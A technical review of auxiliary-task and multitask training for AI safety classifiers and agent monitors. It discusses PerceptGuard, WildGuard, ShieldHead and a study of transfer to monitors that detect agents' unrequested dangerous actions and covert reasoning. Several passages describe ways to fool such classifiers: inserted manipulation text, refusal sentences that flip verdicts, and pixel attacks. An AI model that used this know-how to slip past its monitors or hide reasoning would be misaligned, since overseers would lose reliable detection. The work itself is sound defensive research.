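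Comparing gradients in training can also miss the most useful tasks. Suppose the aim and the word coincide on every training example, the classifier adds up its evidence linearly, and the signal for the word is 2.25 times as large. The main gradient in training then always points along (0.4, 0.9) or in the opposite direction. An auxiliary task with gradient (0.9, −0.4) strengthens the aim and weakens the word. Its dot product with the main gradient is zero in training, so a developer who discarded tasks with a training cosine near zero would discard it, but in deployment the dot product is 0.56, twice that of A. Moving in this direction doesn't change the main training loss, because it exchanges one feature for the other and keeps the scores on the training examples the same.

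In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the one-step argument on real networks. They trained an image classifier to recognise objects in paintings, or in quick drawings, and used other styles of image as auxiliary tasks. Starting from a half-trained model, they took one training step on both losses, varying the weight of the auxiliary loss, and compared the cosine similarity of the two gradients with the change in performance on validation data. The correlation was weak, and the harm was sometimes greater when the gradients agreed closely. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced the auxiliary task with a penalty on large model weights. Such a penalty can reduce overfitting even when its gradient conflicts with that of the main loss.

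Jiang and colleagues found that the distance between the training mixture and the test data better predicted whether an auxiliary loss would help. For paintings, a small auxiliary weight moved the mixture closer to the test data and improved performance, while a large weight moved it away again and hurt performance. For quick drawings, every increase in the weight increased the distance, and no weight helped. However, they measured distance by the model's lack of confidence on the test data. A safety classifier that relies on a shortcut may be confident and wrong, in which case this measure would not reveal the problem.

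Although the gradient of the main loss is unknown in deployment, developers can sometimes calculate the gradient of the auxiliary loss there. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier that also predicted how far each image had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Nobody has to label the rotations, because the computer applies them. Before classifying each test image, they updated the encoder for ten steps on the rotation loss for that image alone. They proved that this kind of update helps a convex model when the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses are sufficiently correlated.

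A classifier trained only on still images and object labels classified 41.4% of video frames correctly. Adding the rotation task during training raised this to 42.4%, and updating on each test image raised it to 45.2%. The update raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left accuracy on aeroplanes at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to rotation being a more meaningful task for dogs, which fits the gradient argument. In their online version, the encoder adapts further because it keeps each update for the next input. That would be risky in a safety classifier, since attackers choose some of its inputs.

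### Side information as an input or a target

*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves a result that doesn't require the gradients to agree. The paper studies how to use side information that is easy to get for every example, such as climate records for the location in a satellite image. A model can take this information as an additional input or learn to predict it.

In their setup, x is an input of d numbers, y is the label and z is the side information. A smaller set of k features, w, affects both y and z. Hidden variables u, which are independent of x, can also affect both:

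w = Bx

y = θ_w · w + θ_u · u + noise

z = Aw + Cu

One study compared three linear models. The baseline predicts y from x. The input model predicts y from x and z. The output model first learns to predict z from x on unlabelled data, with only k numbers passing between its two layers, then learns to predict y from those k numbers. The output model doesn't need z in deployment.

With enough labelled examples, the input model beats the baseline on data like the training data if u affects y, because z contains information about u that x does not. Outside the training distribution, it can do worse than the baseline. In Xie and colleagues' counterexample, one part of z is irrelevant to y, but a model fitted to a finite sample still gives it a small coefficient. Suppose that coefficient is 0.05. If the irrelevant part stays below 1 in training, the error is negligible, but if it reaches 100 in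 deployment, the prediction is off by 5. The baseline avoids this error because it doesn't use z. However large the training set, the input model has a higher expected error than the baseline on some deployment distribution.

The theorem for the output model is

E[R_ood(output model)] ≤ E[R_ood(baseline)]

where R_ood is the mean squared error on deployment data and E averages over possible training sets. It holds for any noise distribution, for any deployment distribution of x and u that meets some mild conditions, and for any number of labelled examples from m + d upwards, where m is the number of hidden variables. An unlucky training set can still make the output model worse.

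A case with two features shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose y and z depend only on a core feature, but a shortcut has a correlation of 0.95 with it in training. Both features have a variance of 1, the noise in y has a variance of 1, and there are 100 labelled examples. The baseline has to estimate two coefficients for features that nearly always move together, so it can't easily tell which one deserves the weight. The output model has already learned from z to ignore the shortcut, and it estimates one coefficient. The usual least-squares formulas give these approximate expected squared errors, on top of the unavoidable noise:

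| Core feature and shortcut | Baseline | Output model |
|---|---|---|
| Agree (1, 1) | 0.0103 | 0.0100 |
| Disagree (1, −1) | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The two models would score about the same on inputs where the features agree, although one has 40 times the error of the other on inputs where the features disagree. The baseline's error here comes entirely from having few labels, and it would fall to 0.004 with 10,000 examples instead of 100. The theorem is about separating correlated features with fewer labels, so it does not cover a network that keeps relying on a shortcut no matter how many labels it gets.

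Xie and colleagues then tested neural networks on three datasets, using between 1% and 10% of the available labels. On CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the networks predicted a gender label, with seven attributes such as makeup and beards as side information. In the OOD photographs, the person wore a hat. On Cropland, the networks identified farmland in satellite images of Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, with the location and several vegetation measurements as side information. The OOD images came from Indiana and Kentucky. On Landcover, the networks classified terrain from satellite readings outside Africa, with climate data as side information. The OOD readings came from Africa. The table shows accuracy in percent on familiar and OOD data.

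| Model | CelebA, familiar / OOD | Cropland, familiar / OOD | Landcover, familiar / OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.5 / 72.6 | 94.5 / 90.3 | 75.9 / 58.3 |
| Side information as input | 92.4 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 84.2 | 76.6 / 54.8 |
| Side information as output | 94.0 / 77.7 | 95.1 / 91.6 | 72.5 / 61.0 |
| In-N-Out | 93.4 / 79.4 | 95.5 / 91.9 | 77.4 / 61.5 |

On both satellite datasets, using the side information as an input improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Using it as an output improved OOD accuracy on all three datasets but lowered accuracy on familiar Landcover data by 3.4 points. The OOD gains on the satellite datasets were modest, at 1.3 and 2.7 points, and on Landcover the 90% intervals for the baseline and the output model overlap slightly. On CelebA, both uses gave equal OOD accuracy, probably because a beard is about as predictive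 with a hat as without one.

The last row combines both uses. The input model labels additional familiar examples, and a network that has already learned to predict z then trains on them. On Landcover, this recovered the performance lost on familiar data while keeping the OOD gain.

The choice of side information also mattered. On Cropland, including location gave the best accuracy on familiar data. Using the vegetation measurements as inputs without location barely changed accuracy on familiar data and raised OOD accuracy by 1.5 points. Location helps a model fill in gaps between known places but is of little use in a new state. The list of suspicious words in task B is likewise informative only where the training data came from.

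The source of the unlabelled data may matter even more. In a smaller Landcover experiment with equal amounts of data, networks that learned to predict z only on familiar examples reached 57.7% OOD accuracy, compared with 59.3% for those that used only African examples and 59.8% for those that used a mixture. The intervals overlap, and the same comparison on Cropland showed no significant difference. Still, the gradient argument predicts this pattern, because an auxiliary loss on deployment inputs can give the encoder information about which features vary there.

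### Where the assumptions fail for a language model

The theorem's guarantee depends on the narrow layer between input and label. In the linear model, the main head receives only the k numbers that helped to predict z, so it can't use a shortcut that those numbers leave out. But a fine-tuned language model's encoder has thousands of dimensions, enough to represent both the aim and the word. The output model in the theorem also fixes its features before it is trained on any labels, whereas in joint training the main loss keeps changing the encoder and can bring the shortcut back.

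The theorem also requires y and z to depend on the same features of the input, and z has to reveal all of them. Many safety labels would fail this condition. A label for the general topic, such as "currency", applies to both the printer request and its harmless counterpart about stage money. A narrow encoder trained only to predict the topic could discard the difference between them that determines the verdict.

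The relationships between x, y and z also have to stay the same in deployment, and only the mix of inputs and hidden variables can change. This is a reasonable assumption for vegetation, which looks much the same on either side of a state border, but less so for harmful requests, because a company may revise its policy and people may invent new code words. The hidden variables have to be independent of the input too, but a hidden variable such as who is asking usually affects how the request is written.

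The data requirements are just as demanding. Xie and colleagues assume unlimited unlabelled examples from both distributions, with z attached to each. Climate records exist for every place on Earth, but people have to annotate harm types, and they can't annotate attacks that haven't happened yet. The labelled examples also have to outnumber the input dimensions, and even Wu and Wei's smaller probe has 3,584 input dimensions.

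The theorem excludes inputs whose features coincide exactly. In the two-feature example, a correlation of 1 would make the formula for the baseline's error divide by zero. The theorem therefore does not cover Jayabahu's ally conversations, where the truth and the prescribed answer always match.

The networks in the satellite experiments also broke several of these assumptions and still improved. Predicting side information may therefore work in a language model even when an assumption fails, but the developer has to test whether it does. A linear probe with a narrow shared layer on frozen activations would come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions.

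### Robustness to deliberate attack

Some researchers separately claim that training on several tasks makes a model harder to attack. An attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails, so good performance on unfamiliar data doesn't imply resistance to attack. The mathematics is also different, because it concerns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the parameters. When this gradient is steep, a small change to the input can raise the loss a lot.

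Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, considered an attacker who tries to raise the average loss over M tasks at once. If the tasks' input gradients are independent, have mean zero and are similar in size, they partly cancel in the average. The model's vulnerability, meaning the largest increase in loss that a small change can cause, is then proportional to 1/√M. Four independent tasks would halve it. If every pair of gradients has correlation ρ, the factor becomes

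√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

With four tasks and ρ = 0.5, vulnerability falls by only 21%, and with ρ = 1 it doesn't fall at all.

This theorem is barely relevant to an ordinary safety classifier. Someone who wants the printer request to pass only needs to change the verdict, and the operator has usually discarded the auxiliary head. The averaging that protects the joint loss does not apply to the main loss alone.

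Mao and colleagues' evidence about attacks on a single task comes from experiments. They trained models on 110 pairs of main and auxiliary tasks, using images of indoor scenes, then attacked only the main task by changing each pixel slightly. The auxiliary task improved performance under attack in 90 pairs, with an average relative gain of about 10%, and improved performance on unaltered images in 70 pairs.

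Adding image reconstruction as an auxiliary task gave little protection in absolute terms. On street scenes, a model trained only to label objects scored 48.6 out of 100 on unaltered images and 10.2 under a 100-step attack. With the auxiliary task, the scores were 49.6 and 11.2, so both models were close to useless under attack. These attacks alter pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, whereas someone attacking a safety classifier can paraphrase a request, encode it or put it inside a story.

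Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the work on a larger scale in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning: Promises and Illusions* (2022). They trained 935 models on combinations of the same 11 tasks. They confirmed the earlier finding when they limited the total size of the attack's change to the image, but auxiliary tasks didn't reliably help when they instead limited the change to each pixel. Larger changes and larger encoders also removed the benefit. With the two larger versions of one standard encoder, 80% of the multitask models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than the matching single-task models.

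In another experiment, adjusting the task weights at first appeared to work very well. The table shows the relative increase in error when an attacker targets a model's object labels, so 0.82 means the error rose by 82%. PGD is a standard attack that follows the gradient in repeated steps, and Auto-PGD is a stronger version that adapts its steps as it goes.

| Auxiliary task | Equal weights, PGD | Tuned weights, PGD | Tuned weights, Auto-PGD |
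|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | (no weights to tune) | 0.89 |
| Depth | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Surface orientation | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Edges | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, every auxiliary task made the model more vulnerable. Tuning the weights seemed to reduce the damage by about a third compared with the single-task model, but this gain almost disappeared under the stronger attack. The tuned weights had probably made the gradient harder for PGD to follow without making the model much harder to fool.

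The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mao and colleagues ran their 110-pair experiment with a small encoder, a pixel limit half the later study's default, and auxiliary weights of 0.1 or 0.01, and they did not use Auto-PGD. Their result may hold in that setting, but it only weakly supports a general rule that more tasks bring more robustness. According to Ghamizi and colleagues, the vulnerability of the individual tasks matters more than their number. Their theorem gives an upper limit on how much an additional task can increase the vulnerability of the joint loss. With equal weights, that limit depends on the new task and the most vulnerable existing one, not on the number of tasks.

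Sharing a network between tasks can itself be a weakness. *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that attacks transferred more easily between tasks that shared more of the network.

Auxiliary tasks look more promising when combined with adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked examples. In *GAT*, Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added auxiliary tasks to this procedure, along with a penalty on the curvature of the combined loss and automatic adjustment of its weights. On chest X-rays, AUROC under attack rose from 0.50 to 0.83. This large improvement came from the full method, so the auxiliary tasks may account for only part of it.

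An operator could also keep the second output in deployment and check it against the first. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this for images by checking for disagreement between a model that locates objects and one that outlines them. A safety classifier could similarly flag a request that its main head scores as harmless but its auxiliary head labels as fraud. The attacker would then have to fool both heads at once, which is much closer to the situation Mao's theorem describes.

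## Predicting harm type, attack type and refusal alongside the verdict

The simplest auxiliary labels describe examples that a developer already has. Besides the type of harm and any disguise, an annotator can record which words make the printer request harmful, how serious it is and, if a model has answered it, whether the answer was a refusal. A binary verdict alone lets the encoder treat all harmful requests alike, but each extra label penalises it for ignoring some difference between examples. However, the network can often predict the extra label from a cue that has little to do with harm.

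| Extra label | What the encoder has to keep | Easier cue that may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | The subject of the request | Topic words, which harmless requests share |
| Attack type | How the request expresses its aim | The style of one attack method |
| Refusal | Whether the response does what the user asked | Stock phrases such as an apology |
| Token labels | Where in the text the harm begins | Alarming individual words |
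| Severity | How close the case is to the borderline | One dataset's labelling habits |

### How much a detailed label adds

Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, show how to separate what a detailed label adds from what the verdict already contains. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct type, "fraud", and 0.8 to all harmful types together. Its loss on the detailed label is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, which splits into two parts:

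−ln 0.5 = −ln 0.8 − ln(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.22 + 0.47

The 0.22 is the loss on the verdict, and the 0.47 is the loss from not knowing which harmful type it is. An encoder that keeps only the verdict can do no better at predicting the type than guess from how common each one is, so a lower average loss means that the encoder has kept information beyond the verdict.

Training on detailed labels can't replace the main loss. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the encoder represents every type perfectly and the type head makes almost no errors, but a separate safety head gets every verdict wrong.

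The encoder may already represent harm categories without training on the extra label. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) fitted a linear readout of ten harm categories to the hidden states of a general language model, using only harmful prompts. AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.972 across the categories. It already averaged 0.903 at the model's first block, where the hidden states probably still reflect individual words more than intentions. A category loss may therefore only preserve topic information the encoder learned in pretraining.

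### PerceptGuard's four losses

PerceptGuard, the classifier that Jiang and colleagues introduce, combines more kinds of extra label. It screens requests to systems that generate video with sound, where a request can include text, images, audio and video. It starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model that accepts all four, and trains for three epochs on 87,211 records. The total loss is

L = L_cls + L_rel + L_gen + L_intent

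Each loss has a weight of 1 and applies only to records with the necessary labels. L_cls is the ordinary classification loss on requests and responses, and on the separate parts of a request, such as text and image, when these have their own labels. L_gen trains the model to write a rationale and a verdict.

L_intent trains the model to name the attack type. A "direct" request states its harmful aim openly, a "jailbreak" disguises it, an "adversarial" request uses optimised text or slightly altered audio, and a "temporal" request splits a harmful event into steps that look harmless separately. Safe requests are labelled "benign". The model predicts the label from the same hidden state that the safety head uses, and again as a field in its written answer.

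L_rel compares the risk score of the whole request, r_J, with the scores of its parts. It consists of three penalties, each for a different pattern of labels:

| Parts | Whole request | Required relation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless | Harmful | r_J ≥ max r_i + 0.2 | max(0, 0.2 + max r_i − r_J) |
| Exactly one harmful | Harmful | r_J ≥ r_h − 0.05 | max(0, r_h − r_J − 0.05) |
| All harmless | Harmless | r_J ≤ max r_i + 0.05 | max(0, r_J − max r_i − 0.05) |

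Here r_i is the score of part i alone, and r_h is the score of the one harmful part. Suppose someone sends a photograph of a twenty-pound note with the text "show me how to print forty of these at home". The text alone scores 0.10, the photograph 0.15 and the combination 0.25. The combination should score at least 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35, so the penalty is 0.10. For this penalty, training treats the scores of the parts as constants, so it can't reduce the penalty by lowering them. The penalty disappears once the combination scores 0.35, but PerceptGuard flags only scores above 0.5, so the classification loss has to raise the score past that threshold.

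Jiang and colleagues had another model label the parts of 9,329 records. GPT-6 checked the labels, and humans audited a tenth of the records. The relation loss can only raise the score of the whole request in 6,536 records. It can lower the score in 1,582, of which 1,579 involve video, three involve images and none involve audio. For text with an image or audio, the classifier therefore learns almost nothing about harmless combinations from the relation loss.

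When PerceptGuard runs, a linear layer with 2,048 weights turns the hidden state at the end of the input into a probability of harm. This takes one pass, and the model doesn't have to write a rationale, name the attack type or score the parts separately.

### What the ablation shows

Jiang and colleagues trained four versions, adding one loss at a time. They tested each on Multi2AV-Safety, their benchmark of 11,024 harmful requests that combine at least two media, and on 32 existing tasks. All results are percentages.

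| Losses | Multi2AV-Safety recall | Request F1 | Response F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 71.43 | 87.44 | 74.05 |
| + relation | 76.24 | 88.60 | 73.39 |
| + rationale | 82.18 | 89.01 | 72.56 |
| + attack type | 86.06 | 88.98 | 74.83 |

When trained with the classification loss alone, PerceptGuard has almost the same recall as GuardReasoner-Omni (71.50%), an earlier classifier whose training set supplied most of PerceptGuard's data. The three added losses therefore account for essentially all of PerceptGuard's lead over GuardReasoner-Omni on this benchmark.

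The losses are added in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what each contributes on its own. The 3.88 points for attack type are the gain from adding that loss to a model that already has the relation and rationale losses. Alone, it might add more, because the model may learn some of the same things from the other losses, or less, because it may depend on them. *SelfGuard* (2026), a detector of jailbreaks that combine text and images, has a more informative ablation that tests three self-supervised tasks alone, in pairs and all together. All three together worked best, but one task that was competitive alone on one benchmark did noticeably worse alone on another.

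Multi2AV-Safety contains only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall. On SPA-VL, a set of 14,000 responses to questions about images, adding the relation loss and then the rationale loss cut missed harmful responses from 1,335 to 719 and then 425, but raised false alarms from 3,132 to 4,404 and then 5,279. Judging from the F1 scores, about half the responses are safe, so the share of safe responses flagged rose from about 45% to 75%. Some of the recall gained on Multi2AV-Safety may likewise come from flagging more readily.

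The attack-type loss reversed the decline in response F1, with SPA-VL accounting for about 1.8 of the 2.3 points regained. Request F1 did not improve, which is odd because the attack-type label describes the request. An encoder that represents the request's harm more clearly may be less likely to attribute that harm to the response.

The full model flagged 8.55% of 550 harmless requests, compared with 24.00% for GuardReasoner-Omni. It also flagged 42.52% of 428 harmless text-image pairs chosen to look unsafe. Jiang and colleagues do not report these rates for the other three versions, so the effect of each loss on false alarms is unknown. They made the 550 requests by removing the harmful parts of direct attacks, so the set contains no harmless requests written like jailbreaks. An attack-type loss might make a classifier flag such requests, since every label for a disguised request also implies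 that it is harmful.

### Whether the attacks were unfamiliar

The training data contains none of the benchmark's requests, scenarios or exact attack templates, but its attack labels follow the benchmark's categories. Jiang and colleagues also added 836 attacks made with five published methods to the training data, and used the same five methods to build the benchmark.

The training data has only 158 adversarial requests, all made with DiffZOO, which optimises text, or AdvWave, which alters speech. The benchmark uses these two methods and one other. The attack-type loss helped most on these requests, raising recall from 81.64% to 94.87%. With so few examples, the encoder may have learned to recognise traces of DiffZOO and AdvWave. The benchmark's jailbreaks use many more methods that are absent from the training data, and recall on them rose less, from 77.43% to 83.12%. Shared methods alone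 don't explain the pattern, however, because temporal attacks use the same method in the training data and the benchmark, yet recall on them rose only from 90.34% to 91.72%.

The imbalance between attack types also limits what the model can learn from the label, because about 91% of the harmful training records are direct attacks. Guessing the type of a harmful request from these frequencies already gives an average loss of about 0.35, compared with 1.39 if the four types were equally common, so most records leave little loss to reduce.

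The benchmark is less familiar in its formats. Every training record contains a single medium or text with one other medium. The benchmark also has images with audio, for example, and requests with three or four media. Pooling the published results by format gives these recalls:

| Losses | Text with one other medium (4,849 requests) | Combinations absent from training (6,175 requests) |
|---|---|---|
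| Classification | 59.8% | 80.6% |
| + relation | 68.6% | 82.3% |
| + rationale | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| + attack type | 83.2% | 88.3% |

The attack-type loss raised recall by 6.7 points on familiar formats and 1.7 on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar formats had less room for improvement, but the loss also removed a smaller share of the misses there, 13% compared with 28%. Of the 428 additional requests it caught, 303 combined text with an image. On text with audio, recall fell from 88.59% to 83.12%.

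The gains are therefore evidence of out-of-distribution generalization to new scenarios and, to a smaller extent, to new combinations of media. They don't show whether the classifier generalizes to new kinds of attack. To test that, a developer would have to leave one attack type and its label out of the training data, then measure recall on that type with and without the attack-type loss.

### Refusal labels and WildGuard

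WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter moderation model from 2024, is an older example of joint training on prompt harm, response harm and refusal. Rao and colleagues separated refusal from harm because neither determines the other. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, an explanation and a needless refusal are both harmless. Adding a refusal label makes the encoder distinguish these two responses, which a binary harm label alone does not require.

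They compared the joint model with three models that each learned one task:

| Test | Joint F1 | Single-task F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm, public benchmarks | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| Prompt harm, WildGuard's own test set | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Response harm, public benchmarks | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| Response harm, WildGuard's own test set | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Refusal, XSTest | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Refusal, WildGuard's own test set | 88.6 | 87.3 |

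Rao and colleagues write that joint training helped on every task except refusal detection on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look unsafe and contrasting harmful ones. Their figures also show a small loss on prompt harm. The only large gain is six points for response harm on public benchmarks. The corresponding gain on WildGuard's own test set is 0.6 points, so joint training seems to have helped mainly on data from other sources.

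The refusal label may have had little to do with this. The single-task comparison removes the prompt-harm and refusal tasks together. A model trained only to classify response harm also can't learn from the 48,783 training prompts that have no response. In another ablation, Rao and colleagues kept all three tasks but removed 9,491 prompts written by human annotators, none of which had a response. F1 for response harm on the public benchmarks fell to 76.4, the same as the single-task score. The benefit of joint training may therefore come mostly from training on a wider range of prompts. Isolating the effect of the refusal label would require training on the same text with and without it, which Rao and colleagues do not report doing.

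Classifiers may also use refusal wording as a shortcut for judging a response harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) changed WildGuard's verdict to harmless on 37.72% of harmful test responses by inserting a sentence of apology and refusal. However, they trace this to an imbalance in the training data, not to the refusal task.

### Token labels and ShieldHead

A verdict on a whole response doesn't require the encoder to represent where the harm begins. Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, trained a small classifier to score every token as well. It reads the last-layer hidden states of a chat model while the model is writing, and adds 0.4 milliseconds to the 48 that an 8-billion-parameter model takes per token. Its loss is

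L = L_prompt + L_response + λ · L_token

The same small network makes the token and sentence predictions, so the token loss can change the verdict even though the chat model's hidden states are only inputs to that network.

Labelling every token by hand would be very expensive, so Xuan and colleagues first gave each token the label of its sentence. These labels are often wrong, because an unsafe sentence contains many harmless words. During training, they kept a running average of the hidden states that the classifier most confidently classified as safe, and another of those it most confidently classified as unsafe. They then gradually moved each token's label towards the average that its hidden state resembled more. The table shows average F1 on public benchmarks with and without this label cleaning.

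| Training | Prompt harm | Response harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels only | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Sentence labels and uncleaned token labels | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Sentence labels and cleaned token labels | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Cleaned token labels only | 73.7 | 77.6 |

This ablation isolates the effect of the extra label. Uncleaned token labels made the classifier slightly worse, while cleaned ones improved it by 1.4 points on prompts and 1.7 on responses. The response gain is less certain, because the study's comparison of chat models gives Llama-3.1-8B the same prompt score as the ablation (78.1) but a lower response score (79.7). If both results come from the same model, the improvement on responses could be zero. Using five layers instead of one in the classifier raised F1 by more than the token loss did, by 4.7 points on prompts and 5.0 on responses.

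The cleaned token labels come from the sentence verdicts and the chat model's own hidden states. Nobody labelled individual tokens for training, so any benefit must come from encouraging the classifier to treat similar tokens alike. Xuan and colleagues checked the token predictions on 30 hand-labelled conversations and found an F1 of 84.7%. About 65% of those tokens were unsafe, so flagging every token would have given an F1 of about 79%.

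### Severity and category heads in current classifiers

Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" severity label between safe and unsafe, for cases on which reasonable policies differ. To create it, its developers trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then had each model label data it had not been trained on. They labeled an example controversial when the models disagreed. An operator can count controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

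The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the 4-billion-parameter generative version with and without this label. With the label, F1 rose from 71.1 to 80.9 in loose mode on ToxicChat, which is labeled permissively, and from 86.1 to 90.9 in strict mode on Aegis, which is labeled strictly. These gains depend on choosing the mode that suits each benchmark. Averaged over all seven prompt benchmarks, F1 was 85.8 without the label, 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. The label gives operators a useful choice of threshold, but these prompt averages are no evidence that training with it improved the encoder's features. On responses, strict mode raised average F1 from 82.2 to 83.1, mostly because F1 rose 5.4 points on the written reasoning of other models.

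The ablation study for Qwen3Guard's generative version doesn't cover the category or refusal labels. Xuan and colleagues left harm categories to future work, and neither PerceptGuard's ablation nor WildGuard's includes a category loss. Current classifiers commonly predict harm categories, but none of these studies shows whether doing so improves the verdict. In Qwen3Guard's streaming version, the category loss applies only to unsafe and controversial cases, so it trains the encoder to distinguish fraud from violence, for example, but never directly penalises it for confusing the printer request with the one about stage money.

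## Training one monitor on several classification tasks

Harm categories, attack types and refusal labels describe examples that the classifier already trains on. A developer can also add a task with its own examples and question. For example, someone building a monitor for AI agents might add chat conversations labeled by whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. The new examples may contain combinations of features that the main dataset lacks, but the monitor then has to answer the right question for each example.

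Developers can give each task a separate head, or they can put the question in the prompt and use one output for every task. In the second design, the monitor reads a rule q and a transcript x, then assigns a probability to the answer y. With K tasks, the total loss is

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_K L_K

where L_k is the average of −ln p(y | q_k, x) over the examples of task k. If the operator cares only about task 1, the other tasks are auxiliary objectives. There is no auxiliary head to discard after training, and the operator can write a new rule without retraining. A new head would need labelled examples first.

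In *STAND-Guard*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a moderation model this way from Mistral-7B. Each prompt contains a written guideline that defines what to flag. They trained the model on 20 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting privacy violations, and tested it on 38 English yes-or-no tasks not used in training. Average F1 rose from 0.400 to 0.577, close to GPT-4-Turbo's 0.588. F1 rose on 29 tasks, stayed the same on two and fell on seven.

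### Chat data for an agent monitor

Martin and Roger tested this kind of transfer for monitors, using Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each prompt gives some criteria and a transcript, and the model answers "1" if the transcript meets the criteria or "0" if it doesn't. They trained the models with LoRA, as Hopkins and colleagues did, and computed the loss only on the answer token. The monitor's score is the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of "1" and "0".

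| Dataset | Examples | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | Does a chat user want help with hacking, online fraud or similar harm? |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 | Does a chat user want help with chemical weapons? |
| ControlArena | 4,000 | Did an AI agent take a dangerous action that nobody requested? |
| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 | Is a model secretly solving a maths problem while it answers a biology question? |
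| IMDB | 25,000 | Is a film review positive? |

The main task, ControlArena, has four environments. Martin and Roger used two for training and two for testing, so even a monitor trained directly on agent transcripts was tested in environments it hadn't seen. Training only on cyber harm recovered 75% of the AUROC gain from direct training. They chose the learning rate that worked best for direct training, so the 75% may understate how much cyber data can help.

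Chemical harm and film reviews transferred less well. The two harm datasets share similar generation methods and a two-turn format, so format alone can't explain why cyber harm did better. The reason may be its subject, since ControlArena's agents work on coding tasks and one example side task in the study's materials is an unrequested change to a security policy. A model that had learned to detect hostile uses of computers could catch many such actions without comparing what the agent did with what the user wanted, but it might miss unrequested actions unrelated to security.

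Covert Reasoning should be a better test of this, because a hidden maths problem has no connection to hacking. However, the model trained on film reviews did surprisingly well on it. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that dataset. But poor calibration alone doesn't lower AUROC, so training must also have improved the ranking. Some of the transfer may come from practice at giving one-token verdicts.

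Another experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model kept the ControlArena training data fixed and added increasing amounts of cyber data, with a separate prompt for each dataset. Performance on both ControlArena and Covert Reasoning was still improving at 14 cyber examples for every agent example. This is useful because labelled examples of agents misbehaving are scarce.

Resistance to manipulation also transferred. Martin and Roger added text to users' cyber requests that was meant to manipulate the classifier into not flagging them. Training on these requests made the monitor more robust to similar text in an agent's own messages. The benefit depended on the learning rate, and at some learning rates a model trained without such text was nearly as robust.

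### Overflowing and sticking

Training on a single question caused two kinds of failure. In the first, which Martin and Roger call overflowing, the classifier applies a broader rule than the one in its prompt. After training on cyber harm, the model also flagged requests about chemical harm and misinformation, although the prompt covered only cyberattacks. A classifier like this might flag the printer request as a cyberattack. That would matter little to an operator who wants to block all harm, but it would mislead one who uses the answer to send cases to the right team.

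In the other failure, sticking, the classifier keeps answering the old question about familiar material. After training a model to classify harm, the researchers changed the question to whether the user was French. On harmful conversations like those in training, the model kept answering yes, although it had answered the new question correctly before training.

Both failures can arise when training contains only one question, because "follow the prompt" and "flag anything harmful" then fit the labels equally well. Adding tasks may not solve this. If chat conversations always come with the cyber question and agent transcripts always come with the sabotage question, the type of transcript determines the question, and the model can answer without using the prompt. To make the model use the prompt, training has to include different questions about the same material. STAND-Guard's training data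 does this to some extent, since 14 of its 20 tasks are separate questions about one collection of conversations.

Martin and Roger then trained the model on ordinary instructions and responses, which largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the classification task. Instruction-following data covers a huge variety of prompts, so a model that ignores the prompt does badly on it.

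Applying an unfamiliar rule is difficult even for models designed to do so. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an OpenAI classifier that accepts written policies. The model judged one rule at a time, and a conversation counted as correct only if every judgement was right. It got 46.5% of conversations right with ordinary rules and 8.0% with rules that used invented concepts. The second set of policies was also about twice as long and had exceptions, so the fall overstates the difficulty of unfamiliar rules. The study's error rates imply that accuracy on individual rules fell only from about 95% to 92%. GPT-5.5, a general model, fell from 47.8% to 12.1% on the same test, so the difficulty is not specific to safety classifiers.

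### Loss dilution

Combining classification with instruction data can leave the classification examples with very little weight in the loss. Training usually averages the loss over all the tokens the model is learning to produce. A verdict is one token, whereas the instruction responses in Martin and Roger's study averaged about 4,000. In a batch with one verdict and one response of that length, the verdict would get about 1/4,000 of the weight.

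Martin and Roger combined 3,000 single-token verdicts with 200,000 instruction responses totaling about 800 million tokens. Because the loss was averaged over all tokens, the verdicts had about 0.0004% of the total weight. This was in effect the same as giving the instruction task an auxiliary weight of about 267,000. When the researchers shuffled the two kinds of data together, the model lost much of the benefit of classification training.

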